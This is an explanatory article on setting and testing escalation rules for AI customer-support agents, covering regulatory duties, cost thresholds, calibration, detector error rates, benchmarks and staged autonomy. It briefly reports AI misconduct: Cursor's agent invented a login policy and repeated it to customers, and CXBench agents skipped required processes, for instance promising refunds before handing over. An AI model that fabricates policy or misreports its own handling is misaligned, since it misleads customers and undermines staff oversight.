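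Under the handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, a complaint includes any spoken or written expression of dissatisfaction about a financial service, justified or not, that alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. The customer doesn't have to use the word "complaint". "Why did you take the payment twice? I couldn't pay my rent" meets the definition, although it is phrased as a question.

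Under the FCA's *DISP 1.6 Complaints time limit rules*, the firm must then send a prompt written acknowledgement and, if the complaint is about payment services or electronic money, generally a final response within 15 business days. An agent could send the acknowledgement, which is mostly standard text. The danger is that it refunds the second payment and marks the question as answered without recording the complaint.

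Requests for personal data are just as easy to miss. *A guide to subject access*, from Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains that people can make a valid request in speech, in writing or on social media, without any set form of words. The company normally has one month to respond, although time spent checking identity or getting a necessary clarification may not count. So a comment under an Instagram photo asking "what have you got on me?" can be a valid request, and the company should not post its answer there.

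Companies can answer routine questions about an account without the formal process for subject access requests, according to the ICO's *How do we recognise a subject access request (SAR)?*, older guidance now under review. So an agent can tell a customer who has logged in what she paid in May.

Since June 2026, British organisations have also had to give people a clear way to complain about how their data is handled, acknowledge each complaint within 30 days, investigate it and report the outcome, according to the ICO's *New data protection complaints law now in force* (2026). The ICO's *How to deal with data protection complaints* (2026) allows no exemptions from having a process, so the boots shop needs one too.

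A message can also contain both a routine question and information that triggers a legal duty. A customer may ask whether the tablets come in a smaller pack and mention that the last ones gave her a rash. An agent that assigns each message to a single class will probably choose "question", answer it and overlook the rash. The check for legal duties should therefore run on every message, separately from the classification that decides the reply.

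### Flags that concern a pattern

A single complaint that the checkout won't take a card is routine, and the agent can suggest trying again. Forty in an hour mean the checkout is broken and the agent's advice is wasting customers' time. Checking messages one at a time won't reveal this, so the software has to count messages by subject and compare each count with the usual rate.

The company has to set the alarm at a number of complaints that chance will seldom produce. Suppose a shop usually gets three complaints an hour about payments, and customers write independently of one another. By the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for random arrivals, it will still get eight or more in about one hour in 84, which for a busy shop means a false alarm every few days. An alarm set at twelve would go off by chance only about once in 14,000 hours, and it would still go off long before the fortieth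 complaint. Customers are not really independent, since a late lorry delays many parcels at once, but the company would want to know about the late lorry too.

Once the alarm goes off, the software should alert a person and pause autonomous replies on that subject. The agent's information may be out of date, for example if it keeps promising delivery from a warehouse that has flooded. The agent may also be adding to the trouble, as Cursor's support agent did when it invented a login policy. During the pause, the agent can send a short message written by staff and keep answering unrelated questions, such as those about opening hours. A person should decide when to lift the pause, because a drop in complaints may only mean that customers have stopped asking.

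Reports of dangerous products usually arrive more slowly. According to the CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026), the company received at least 874 reports between March 2018 and October 2022 of treadmills that stopped, sped up or changed speed unexpectedly, including at least 71 reports of injuries. That is about sixteen reports a month, too few to set off an hourly alarm. The CPSC's *Shimano Agrees to Pay $11.5 Million Civil Penalty* (2026) describes thousands of warranty claims over nearly a decade about bicycle cranksets that could separate and break, with dozens of reported injuries. A safety counter should therefore group messages by product and fault and look back over months. It should include warranty claims, since a customer who wants a new crankset may not mention falling when the old one broke.

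A flag has to reach someone whose job includes telling the regulator. Johnson changed its production twice in 2021 and Shimano made nine rounds of changes, so people at both companies knew about the faults. The Commission penalised the companies for failing to report immediately, and neither case shows that better counting would have been enough.

### Is anger a good reason to escalate?

Some products, including Fin, treat anger as a trigger for handoff. Anger is easy to detect, but it is a poor guide to how serious the problem is. A customer who writes "Your website is a JOKE, how do I reset my password??" needs a link. One who writes "Just to let you know, the cot rail came loose last night, no rush" is describing a fault that could kill a child. Software that ranks the queue by emotion would put the password reset ahead of the cot rail.

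Anger is also common. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2004 estimate that as many as a fifth of call-centre interactions involve hostile, angry customers. If a company with a similar share escalated on anger alone, its staff could spend much of their day on routine requests such as password resets.

Their own research was on a different question, whether a chatbot should seem human. They first analysed 461,689 chats from 2016 and 2017 between a European telecoms company's customers and its chatbot, which had a woman's name, a cartoon portrait and a page about her likes and dislikes. They measured anger by the proportion of angry words, and took using the bot's name as a sign that a customer was treating it like a person. Among customers who used angry words, those who also used the name gave lower ratings, but the name made no difference among the others. Only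 7.5% of chats had a rating. The analysis corrected for this, but customers chose whether to use the name, so this study can't establish a cause.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence. Participants imagined that a new camera had arrived broken just before a trip, and half of them read a version with extra delays and runaround to make them angry. They then used either "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who had a face and wrote "I", or a plain "Automated Customer Service Center". Among angry participants, Jamie averaged 2.09 stars out of five and the plain version 2.58. Among those who read the neutral story, Jamie averaged slightly more, 3.44 against 3.16, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In a parallel test with a sad story, people clearly preferred Jamie.

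Crolic and colleagues' explanation is that people expect human ability from a humanlike bot, and angry people punish it when it falls short. Consistent with this, Jamie's disadvantage disappeared when the bot solved the problem, and also when people expected less of it beforehand. Today's agents solve far more problems than a scripted bot with drop-down menus could, so the effect may be weaker now.

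None of these comparisons included a human employee, so they don't show that angry customers are better off with one. They support a less expensive response to anger, in which the agent drops its name and jokes, goes straight to the problem and offers a person. The agent should hand over an angry customer when there is another reason to, such as a second failed attempt, or when the anger builds up late in a conversation that began calmly.

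### Can an agent tell a customer no?

*When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025), by the consultancy Bain, argues that customers won't accept a refusal from a bot. It compares two customers who dispute a bank fee. When an employee refuses the first, the customer asks for a supervisor, may get angry when the supervisor refuses too, and then moves on. The second is refused by a bot and feels compelled to find a person, even if only to argue. Bain therefore wants companies to transfer complex or high-stakes matters to a person immediately, although it thinks customers may slowly come to accept a bot's refusal if people turn out to give the same answer.

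The bank-fee story is plausible, but Bain didn't test it. Its figures come from a benchmarking service it sells, and show that American bank and telecoms customers score simple digital tasks at about 40 to 50 and complex ones near or below zero. Complex tasks go wrong for many reasons, including the login problems and confusing screens Bain mentions, so a low score could come from a customer who hated the refusal or from one who couldn't find the form.

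Experiments on bad offers suggest the opposite. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) found that when an offer was worse than expected, people were more satisfied and more likely to buy if an AI made it. When the offer was better than expected, they responded more favourably to a person. One example is an Uber passenger whose ride home costs three times as much as the ride out. People tend to assume that an AI has no selfish motive for a bad price and no kind motive for a good one, so they react less strongly to either when it comes from an AI. Garvey and colleagues also advise companies to let an AI announce price rises, delays, cancellations and rejections.

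That advice goes beyond offers, and I doubt it holds for disputes. The passenger offered the expensive ride can take the bus. A customer who asks for a refund has already paid, and only this company can give the money back, so unlike the passenger, she has a reason to argue. Her case may also involve facts the rule didn't anticipate, and then she needs someone who can change the decision. If that is the difference, Bain could be right and so could Garvey and colleagues, but neither compared the two situations.

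Garvey and colleagues also raise the ethical question of whether a company should use an AI to overcome customers' resistance to a poor offer. The problem is more serious when the company owes the customer something. A customer with a valid claim who accepts the agent's refusal costs the company nothing and never appears among the complaints. A low rate of appeals therefore doesn't prove that the refusals were right, so the company should check a sample of them against its policy.

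An agent that refuses things probably shouldn't seem human. The abstract of *Bad News?* (2023) reports that humanlike features make people see stronger intentions behind an AI's offer, so they give it more credit for a good one. The American Marketing Association's *Strategies for Leveraging AI in the Customer Experience* warns that the same features can make customers suspicious when the news is unexpectedly bad or the exchange is adversarial. This fits what Crolic and colleagues found with angry customers.

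The agent can refuse a request when the rule is clear and the customer doesn't dispute the facts. It should state the rule, link to it and offer a transfer to a person in the same message. If the customer asks for an exception or contests what happened, a person with the authority to say yes should decide. Transferring the customer to an employee who can only repeat the refusal adds staff costs without resolving the complaint.

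### Eleven invented messages

The table assumes an online shop in Britain that also sells household goods and medicines, with a 30-day return policy and published opening hours.

| Message | What should happen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "What time do you close on Sunday?" | The agent answers alone. | The hours are on the website, and a mistake costs at most a wasted trip. |
| "Can I return these boots? Got them 12 days ago, never worn." | The agent answers alone and starts the return. | The policy clearly allows it, and staff can cancel a return label. |
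| "Your site is a JOKE. How do I reset my password??" | The agent sends the reset link to the registered address, without jokes or a persona. | The customer is angry, but the request is routine. |
| "I'll see you in court if my refund isn't here!!" (The shop sent it yesterday.) | The agent gives the date and flags the message. | The facts settle the complaint, and the flag covers the small chance that the customer means it. |
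| "I missed the 30 days because I was in hospital. Any chance?" | The agent explains the rule, asks for the dates and escalates to someone who can grant an exception. | The agent has no authority to bend the rule, and the customer may be vulnerable. |
| "FYI the kettle lid came off and I got a small burn. No need to reply." | The agent sends the prepared safety text and escalates at once. | The tone is calm, but someone is hurt and other kettles may have the same fault. |
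| "Someone rang from your shop and I read them the code. Was that OK?" | The agent locks the account, then hands over immediately. | Staff can reverse the lock, but perhaps not a fraudster's purchase. |
| "Do the tablets come in a smaller pack? Last lot gave me a rash." | The agent answers about the pack and sends the exact words to the person who deals with side effects. | The rash may need a report to the manufacturer or a regulator, and the question hides it. |
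| "What have you got on me? Send me all of it." (Instagram comment) | The agent replies publicly that it will continue in private, records the date and escalates. | This can be a valid data-access request, and personal data must not appear in the comments. |
| "Your driver shouted a racist name at my son." | The agent acknowledges the report and escalates to someone outside the driver's team. | The company must investigate before it takes a position. |
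| "Card declined again, is it you or me?" (The fortieth in an hour) | The software alerts whoever is on duty, and the agent sends only the text that staff have written about the fault. | The agent's usual advice is now wrong. |

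## How are escalation rules set and tested?

A company uses triggers to decide how to handle messages that mention an injury, threaten legal action or ask for a person. Most messages match no trigger, and for those the company has to decide how likely a mistake by the AI agent must be before it pays someone to step in.

### Weighing a mistake against a person's time

Suppose the agent has drafted a reply, and p is the chance that the reply is wrong. If a wrong reply costs L, sending the draft costs pL on average. Passing the message to a person costs H, which covers the person's time and the customer's extra wait. People make mistakes too, with a chance of q, so escalating costs H + qL on average. Escalating is cheaper when pL is greater than H + qL, and dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

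escalate when p > H/L + q

In an invented example, escalating costs $5 and staff get one reply in fifty wrong, so q is 0.02. A customer asks in a private chat when her boots will arrive, and a wrong date would cost the shop $20 in extra messages and a goodwill credit. The threshold is 5/20 + 0.02, or 0.27, so the agent should send any reply that is less than 27% likely to be wrong. If a draft has a 10% chance of being wrong, sending it costs $2 on average, while passing it to a person costs $5.40.

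Now suppose the agent is going to post the same date under a popular Instagram photo, where the shop estimates a wrong date would cost it $2,000. The threshold falls to 5/2,000 + 0.02, or 0.0225. The draft with a 10% chance of error now costs an average of $200 to send and $45 to escalate.

The shop can only guess at the $2,000, but a wrong guess would barely change the threshold, which would be 0.025 at $1,000 and 0.0205 at $10,000. The estimate matters much more when mistakes are cheaper, since the threshold is 0.52 if a wrong reply costs $10 and 0.07 if it costs $100. For expensive mistakes, the threshold is nearly equal to q, the rate at which the company's own staff are wrong, so the company needs to know that rate.

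The idea dates back at least to the 1950s, when C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters and worked out when they should reject a character instead of guessing, given how bad an error is compared with a rejection. In later research on "learning to defer", Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained classifiers that can pass a case to an expert, taking into account how good the expert is at such cases. In the formula, q then varies from case to case. For example, a support team that sees two customs questions a year may be worse at them than the agent.

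DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same reasoning to language models. They assume the person decides correctly, so q drops out and the threshold is H/L. If a mistake costs four times as much as an escalation, the model should act only when it is at least 75% sure.

An injury report should go to a person mainly because somebody has to decide what to do about the product and answer for the decision. The formula's variables (p, q, L and H) don't cover this, so companies should keep such triggers outside the formula. When a mistake is very costly, H/L is close to zero, and under the formula the company should escalate only if the agent is more likely than a person to be wrong. An agent that made fewer mistakes than the staff would then answer every injury report itself.

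A single L also does not distinguish between kinds of error. The shop loses $60 if the agent wrongly grants a $60 refund, but the customer loses $60 if the agent wrongly refuses one, and the shop may gain if she gives up. A shop that counted only its own losses would let the agent refuse refunds on weak evidence. The shop should also count the customer's loss, and set separate thresholds for granting and refusing refunds.

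The formula also treats each reply as a separate event and the cost of escalation, H, as fixed. But Cursor's agent did its damage by repeating an invented login policy to one customer after another. H also varies, rising at three in the morning or in the week before Christmas, when a customer may wait hours or days for a person. For someone in the middle of a fraud, that wait can do more harm than a wrong reply.

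### Estimating the chance of a mistake

To use the formula, a company needs a value for p, but many rules do without one. A fixed rule escalates whenever a message contains a certain word, concerns a certain topic or involves more than a certain sum. It gives the same result every time, and a new employee can read it. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes word patterns as nearly free to run but unable to catch anything they don't literally contain. A rule that looks for "burn" will catch "the kettle burned me", but it will also catch a question about heartburn tablets and miss "the kettle scalded me". Fixed rules work best for things software can check exactly, such as the size of a refund or the number of times a customer has written.

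Another way is to ask the model how sure it is. My AskAI's *When Should AI Escalate to a Human?* (2026) calls the score "half guesswork", because a model can rate the same answer differently at different times of day. My AskAI sells support agents and deliberately offers no confidence setting, so it is defending its own product, but the research supports part of its case.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction method was on that type of case, then asked it to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 91%. When the researchers left the accuracy out, they inferred the accuracy implied by each model's escalation rate.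 The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and case type.

The averages also hid large errors on individual tasks. Overall, GPT-5-mini behaved as if it were right 80% of the time and was right 78% of the time. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 when judging whether comments were toxic. None of these tasks was customer service, and better models now exist. Still, a company that checks calibration only across its whole inbox could easily miss that its agent escalates too many delivery cases and too few refund cases.

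DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to compare expected costs when deciding whether to escalate. If they gave it the prediction's accuracy, it made the right choice almost every time. If they didn't, the model made up a figure, and its choices were right about 84% of the time overall but only 48% to 68% of the time when a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation. The training solved the easier part of the problem, since ordinary software can also compare two costs.

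Companies can check a model's stated confidence against how often it is right. Suppose a shop has the agent draft replies to several thousand past messages and rate its confidence in each, and staff then mark every draft right or wrong. The agent rated 400 drafts at about 98%, and 372 of those, or 93%, were right. The actual error rate of 7% is still far below the 27% threshold for private order questions, so the agent can keep answering those. Under the Instagram photo, however, the threshold is 2.25%. The software would send the reply because the agent's stated chance of error is only 2%, at an average cost of $140 against $45 for escalating. The shop can correct this by treating a stated 98% as 93%, and it should work out such corrections separately for each topic.

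A company can also train a second model to judge the first. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the Russian technology company T-Tech. The first model suggests the next step in a support case, such as opening a form or sending a message, and staff accept or correct it. The second model, called a critic, learned from those decisions to predict whether staff would accept a suggestion. When used to decide whether to act or defer, the critic had a precision of 74.7%, compared with 70.8% for the first model's own confidence, with almost the same recall.

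That gain is modest, and the critic's training data was flawed. Reviewers who checked a sample of the suggestions that staff had rejected judged that about 37% of all rejections were of acceptable suggestions. Often the employee had only softened the wording or made an optional check, so a critic trained on these records partly learns staff preferences.

Sentiment detectors, which classify the tone of a conversation, are also separate classifiers. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) compares sentiment detection with customers' ratings in 3,911 support conversations, about 9% of which had low ratings. Of the conversations the detector marked negative, 29% had low ratings, and it found only 30% of all the low ratings. A model that predicted satisfaction directly was right about a low rating 51% of the time, but it found only 31% of them. A low rating doesn't always mean the customer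 needed a person, but a company that relied on either method would miss most of its unhappy customers.

Some reasons to escalate appear only over several turns, so the software has to keep track of the conversation. Under one policy in SCOPE's tests, the agent should escalate when a customer raises the same unresolved request at least three times, even in different words. A turn that adds new information doesn't count. SCOPE breaks policies like this into narrow questions for a small model, such as whether two messages ask for the same thing, and uses ordinary code to do the counting. This division helps because keyword rules can't recognise a rephrased request and language models often miscount.

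*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division in a support system for a financial platform. The language model can propose a handover, but fixed code counts clarifying questions and requests for a person and decides whether the handover happens, so one stray word doesn't trigger a transfer. The same code could make a customer ask twice for a person, so clear requests for one should skip the count. Other systems track the customer's mood over the conversation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an algorithm at Alibaba that escalates when it detects frustration or doubt.

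### Questions the agent can answer but shouldn't

Even an accurate estimate of p doesn't show whether the agent has the authority to act, as with the late fee that only a manager can waive. Lowering the escalation threshold would not solve this, because the cases with the clearest answers would be the last to reach the manager.

Kriptomat, one of My AskAI's customers, sends legal and fraud questions to people no matter how confident the agent is. A company that relies on a single confidence threshold to catch these questions has to set it so high that staff also receive simple questions about deliveries.

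Under Shahid and colleagues' protocol, the agent records why it declined to act, with reasons that include insufficient evidence, conflicting policies and the limits of its authority. This is useful because each reason needs a different remedy. If the agent lacks evidence, the company can give it more. My AskAI reports that the share of conversations its agent resolved for Edel Optics rose from 25% to 79% after the retailer connected it to order and delivery records. My AskAI counts every conversation that didn't go to a person as resolved, so the true rise may be smaller, but it didn't require looser escalation rules. If two policies conflict, somebody has to decide which one applies and rewrite the other, and if the agent lacks authority, more information won't help.

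Sometimes the agent needs only one fact from an employee. In another of the protocol's examples, a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling one, and the agent sends an employee a short multiple-choice question. If nobody replies in time, the agent takes a default action, which should be one the shop can undo, such as putting both orders on hold.

Companies can run these checks in order. Software first applies the fixed triggers and the limits on authority, then checks the conversation history. Only messages that pass both steps need an estimate of p and a threshold.

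### Looking for one message in two hundred

Because serious messages are rare, most of the messages a detector flags can be false alarms. Suppose a shop receives 100,000 messages and 500 of them need a person, a base rate of 0.5%. A detector with a recall of 90% finds 450 of these and misses 50. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,500 messages, that adds 1,990 false alarms. Staff therefore receive 2,440 flagged messages, of which about 18% need a person.

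The shop could make the detector more sensitive, so that it finds 98% of the serious messages but wrongly flags 8% of the rest. The table compares the two settings, assuming staff spend three minutes on each flagged message.

| | 90% recall, 2% false alarms | 98% recall, 8% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Serious messages found | 450 | 490 |
| Serious messages missed | 50 | 10 |
| Messages flagged | 2,440 | 8,450 |
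| Precision | 18% | 6% |
| Review time | 122 hours | about 423 hours |

The more sensitive setting finds 40 additional serious messages and takes about 300 more hours, or seven and a half hours per message. At $5 per escalation, its 6,010 additional flags cost about $30,000, or $751 for each additional serious message. The shop should pay that if the average missed message costs more than $751, which is likely if the misses include injuries and fraud. The case for paying is weaker if most of them are refund disputes that the customer will raise again. Staff who read sixteen false alarms for every real case may also stop reading carefully, which would bring the true recall below 98%.

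Reading every message would take 5,000 hours. A small company may not need a detector. Sofar Sounds, which puts on concerts, receives about 750 support requests a month, according to My AskAI, and deliberately sends about 74% of them to people. At three minutes each, it could read all 750 in under 38 hours.

### What the published tests measured

A detector's precision depends on the share of messages that need a person, even if its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. If the shop tested the less sensitive setting on 500 serious messages and 500 ordinary ones, it would catch 450 of the serious ones and wrongly flag 10 of the others, for a precision of 98%. In the inbox, the same setting has a precision of 18%. Readers of any published result therefore need to know what share of the test messages needed a person.

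NatWest, a British bank, tested an agent that talks to customers reporting fraud, scams and disputed payments, and sends each case to the right team. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 30.6% better accuracy than the bank's old phone menu on about 3,000 simulated cases built from real call transcripts. A separate component checks for customers who want to end the chat or seem vulnerable, and directs them elsewhere, such as to a specialist phone line. Its precision and recall were above 90%.

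The paper doesn't give the base rate for that test, so readers can't work out the number of false alarms from the published figures. Vulnerable customers must be far more common than one in 200 among people who have just lost money to a scam, so false alarms are probably less of a problem for NatWest than for the shop. The bank also tested the component with a set of trigger phrases, so the result covers only wording that the testers thought of. A customer who writes "I haven't told my husband and I've stopped opening the post" may use none of those phrases.

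NatWest's experts and a language model also rated conversations with yes-or-no answers. They agreed 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. A company that has a frustration trigger should therefore have people check it, not just another model.

Mazza and Levi report that 143 of the 286 conversations in their test of the three-times policy, or half, called for escalation. The task was to decide whether an agent had escalated when it should have. SCOPE was right 82%, 89% or 95% of the time, depending on which of three inexpensive models answered its questions. When those models were simply given the policy and asked for a verdict, they were right 56%, 66% and 69% of the time. A rival method called AFlow did better than SCOPE with two of the three models.

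An even split is a fair way to compare methods, but it doesn't predict the workload. A checker that got 5% of all conversations wrong, whether or not they needed a person, would find 475 of the 500 serious ones in the shop's 100,000 messages but also raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in eleven would be right.

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* mainly reports on answers and has no separate score for handovers. Wu and colleagues tested their system on 200 conversations not used for training, some of which called for a handover. Improvements raised the share of fully correct conversations from 86.5% to 92.5%, but a system could reach 92.5% while getting most handovers wrong if the test included only a few. After launch, reviewers rated 89.5% of a sample of 1,508 conversations as accurate, compared with 79% for the older system, although the two systems served different customers.

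### Benchmarks that score a transfer

Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) have begun to accept that transferring the customer to a person can be the right answer. Many build on tau-bench, in which a language model plays the customer and the agent must use software tools to solve the problem while following a written policy. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, criticises tau-bench for keeping some tasks that are impossible to solve and for combining scores in a way that overstates how well some models perform.

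In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), the model that judges each conversation can mark it "appropriately transferred", separately from success or failure. *From Transcripts to AI Agents* (2026) counts a correct transfer as a success and also measures the share of calls the agent can complete without a person. Without such scoring, agents would lose marks for handing over cases they had no authority to settle. But in the first benchmark, an agent usually only has to announce a transfer, so it can do well by writing "I'm connecting you with a representative" even though nobody is there to receive the case.

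Other benchmarks try to stop agents from transferring cases just because they are hard. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on phone calls, instructs some simulated callers to refuse a transfer and ask the agent to try something else. *XYEval* (2026) describes an aggressive airline passenger who demands compensation for a flight already taken, and then a supervisor. The agent identifies that the policy forbids a refund but transfers him anyway, which *XYEval* treats as giving in. If a company's policy is to transfer anyone who asks for a person, choosing a model for its high score on such tasks could leave it with an agent that resists those requests.

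*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which is not specific to customer service, combines the precision and recall of an agent's questions to people into one score, called F1. An agent scores badly if it asks about everything or never asks. The shop's detector has an F1 of 0.31 at the less sensitive setting and 0.11 at the more sensitive one, but the more sensitive setting is much better if a missed message costs $10,000. A company shouldn't use F1 to set its threshold, because the score doesn't include the cost of mistakes.

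An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. *CXBench* (2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. The agent reached the right outcome in 69% of runs, but reached it while following the required process in only 14%. That process might include explaining the customer's rights or getting permission before acting. A company that checks only whether the right cases reached a person wouldn't notice if the agent had promised a refund before handing over the case.

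### Testing on the company's own messages

Benchmark designers choose how many of their tasks need a transfer, so a company still has to test its rules on its own customers' messages. It usually starts with a set of past messages that staff have labelled by whether each one needed a person. At a base rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 2,000 messages would contain about ten serious ones, far too few to measure recall. So the company also needs a set of serious messages from its records of injuries, fraud, legal claims and complaints to regulators. It can measure recall on the serious set and the false-alarm rate on the random one, then work out the expected precision, as in the table.

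Past staff replies are a poor standard for testing an agent. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, checked 8,680 factual claims in replies that T-Tech staff wrote to customers about a referral programme. About a quarter lacked full support in the documents and records available to the agent, often because the employee could see customer data that the agent couldn't. A company that marked the agent wrong whenever its reply differed from the employee's would confuse missing information with bad judgement.

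The choice of test messages also matters. Stoianov and colleagues' main test used 500 conversations that the company's old bot had failed to complete, so every one had already gone to a person. Such a set is useful for testing answers to difficult questions, but it can't show how often the agent would escalate routine ones.

The company can rerun the labelled set after every change to the instructions, the documents or the model. Wu and colleagues replayed 200 past conversations through three rounds of small changes to one prompt, keeping everything else fixed, and checked for replies that got worse as well as those that improved. The share of correct turns rose from 89.8% to 92.6%, and the share of conversations with no mistake from 79% to 83.5%. If developers keep adjusting the agent to the same messages, its score will rise faster than its real performance, so they need other messages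 for the final test, like Wu and colleagues' 200 unused conversations.

The next step is a trial run in which the agent reads live messages, drafts replies and records which messages it would have escalated, but sends nothing. Staff answer the customers as usual. The trial shows how well the rules work for new products and current problems, and it can test, for example, whether the agent spots a report of a burn. Because customers are responding to the employee's replies, it can't test whether the agent's replies would annoy a customer into asking for a person three turns later.

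Finding the messages that the agent missed is harder than checking the ones it flagged. At the shop's less sensitive setting, 50 serious messages remain among the 97,560 that the detector passed, or about one in 1,950. Somebody who read a random 1,000 of them would probably find no serious ones. The shop will learn more by tracing each injury claim, fraud report and formal complaint back to the customer's first message.

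A detector that catches every serious message in a test may still miss some in use. If it catches all n of them, the statistical "rule of three" allows 95% confidence that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. To claim a miss rate under 1%, the company therefore needs to test about 300 serious messages without a miss, because a detector that misses exactly 1% would still catch 300 in a row about 5% of the time. If the detector misses one, the company needs about 475 messages to make the same claim.

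At a base rate of 0.5%, it takes about 60,000 messages to collect 300 serious ones. A shop that gets 1,000 messages a week would wait more than a year for them. It can fill the gap with invented messages, but the rule only holds if the cases are independent and typical of what customers write. Three hundred rewordings of the same kettle complaint don't meet that condition. A small shop will often be unable to measure its miss rate, and will have to send whole topics to a person instead of relying on a detector to find the dangerous messages among them.

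### Giving and withdrawing autonomy

The same arithmetic shows how long the agent should work under draft approval. HeyCMO suggests reviewing fifty drafts, but fifty correct drafts in a row rule out only error rates above roughly 6%. About ten in a row would be enough for private order questions, where the threshold is 27%, while public replies, where it is 2.25%, need about 133. The shop should count only drafts that someone has checked, since a hurried reviewer may approve a wrong one.

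Borovkov and colleagues describe how T-Tech gives its system more autonomy one topic at a time. The system first records how staff handle a topic, then suggests steps for them to accept or correct. Next, it carries out the steps that the critic approves, but a person reviews the last step before the case closes. Only after that stage can it complete a case alone. The company sets the critic's threshold to meet a target, for example that staff would have accepted nine out of ten of the important steps taken. Topics with too few cases stay at the stage where staff approve the suggestions, because the company has too little evidence to trust the critic there.

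In a randomised comparison with about 15,500 customers in each group, the average time staff spent per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds, and evaluators who didn't know which system had handled a case found no significant difference in quality. The system completed 45% of sessions by itself. Staff accepted about 87% of its suggested clicks but only 51% of its suggested messages. A company might therefore let an agent look up and prepare cases long before it lets the agent write to customers.

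T-Tech raised the agent's share of traffic in steps for its referral programme. Stoianov and colleagues first tried four versions for nine days, giving each 10% of eligible conversations and keeping the old bot on another 10% for comparison. Tests on past conversations had suggested that the version trained to sound more like the staff would be more helpful, but with real customers it closed 78.6% of conversations without a person, compared with 84.4% for the version they eventually chose. The chosen version and the old bot then each handled 45% of conversations for eight days.

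The company had decided in advance that serious errors must stay below 5%. Reviewers found them in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments, and the true rate probably lay between 0.3% and 1.6%. Within 48 hours, 28.9% of customers came back, compared with 34.1% for the old bot, so the agent was probably not just closing conversations without solving the problem. Satisfaction was slightly lower, but the difference could have been due to chance.

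A 5% limit may be sensible for questions about referral bonuses. With the shop's figures for H and q, it is the right threshold when a wrong reply costs about $167. It would be much too high for anything involving medicines. The company should set the limit for each topic before it sees the results, so that nobody is tempted to change it in response.

Autonomy should also be easy to withdraw. T-Tech watches each topic for warning signs, such as staff rejecting the system's final step more often or customers returning with the same problem. When a warning sign crosses its limit, the system goes back to suggesting steps for staff to approve, but only on that topic. Meanwhile, the company collects new corrections, retrains the models and sets the threshold again.

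The shop could do this with a weekly sample. If somebody reads 100 of the agent's delivery replies every Friday and usually finds two wrong, chance alone would produce seven or more about once in four years. Seven wrong replies would be a good reason to put delivery questions back under draft approval that afternoon. A single reply that missed an injury should be enough.

These samples have to continue after the agent starts answering a topic without staff approval. While staff approve drafts, their corrections record the agent's mistakes, but that record ends when the approvals do. The tests should also be repeated for a new model, even one its maker presents as an improvement, because GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed so much in when they escalated. They should be repeated for a new returns policy too, because the agent was allowed to work alone based on its answers about the old one.

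## Does approving drafts before they are sent catch mistakes?

Draft approval catches some of an AI agent's mistakes, but reviewers often miss mistakes they would have to check a source to find. A reviewer should read the customer's message, the draft and its sources, then approve, edit or reject the draft. Checking the sources takes longest, so a busy reviewer will probably skip that first.

### What the reviewer can see

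Suppose Priya Shah writes to her broadband company, "You've charged me twice this month, and the router is getting really hot. What do I owe?" The agent drafts, "Hi Peter, oops! You owe £42.10, and our double-billing promise gives you a £10 credit." A reviewer who reads only the screen can see that the name is wrong and the tone is too breezy. A reviewer who compares the draft with the message can also see that the agent ignored the hot router, which could be dangerous.

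The other two mistakes aren't obvious from reading the draft. The correct balance is £24.10, but £42.10 looks just as plausible, and many companies could have a double-billing promise. The reviewer has to open Priya's account to find the wrong balance and search the company's policies to find that the promise doesn't exist. Cursor's invented login policy would also have got past a reviewer who checked only names and tone.

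In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested how much lookups help an AI model catch wrong figures planted in short briefs on three companies' finances. The model could look up single lines in the companies' filings. Without lookups, it caught none of the wrong figures in 25 briefs. It caught 32% with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. An experienced employee may sometimes sense that a balance is wrong, but careful reading alone will seldom expose a plausible but wrong number.

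### How often reviewers miss mistakes

Researchers studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms before language models existed. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly. Later researchers used the term automation bias for the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contradictory information. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) separates the resulting errors into two kinds. Approving the invented promise would be an error of commission, and overlooking the router because the draft doesn't mention it would be an error of omission.

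People don't always show this bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the answers and often wanted to finish quickly. When experts did a task from their own job, the bias was much weaker or absent. Support staff should do better than crowd workers because they know the company and may have to deal with the customer again.

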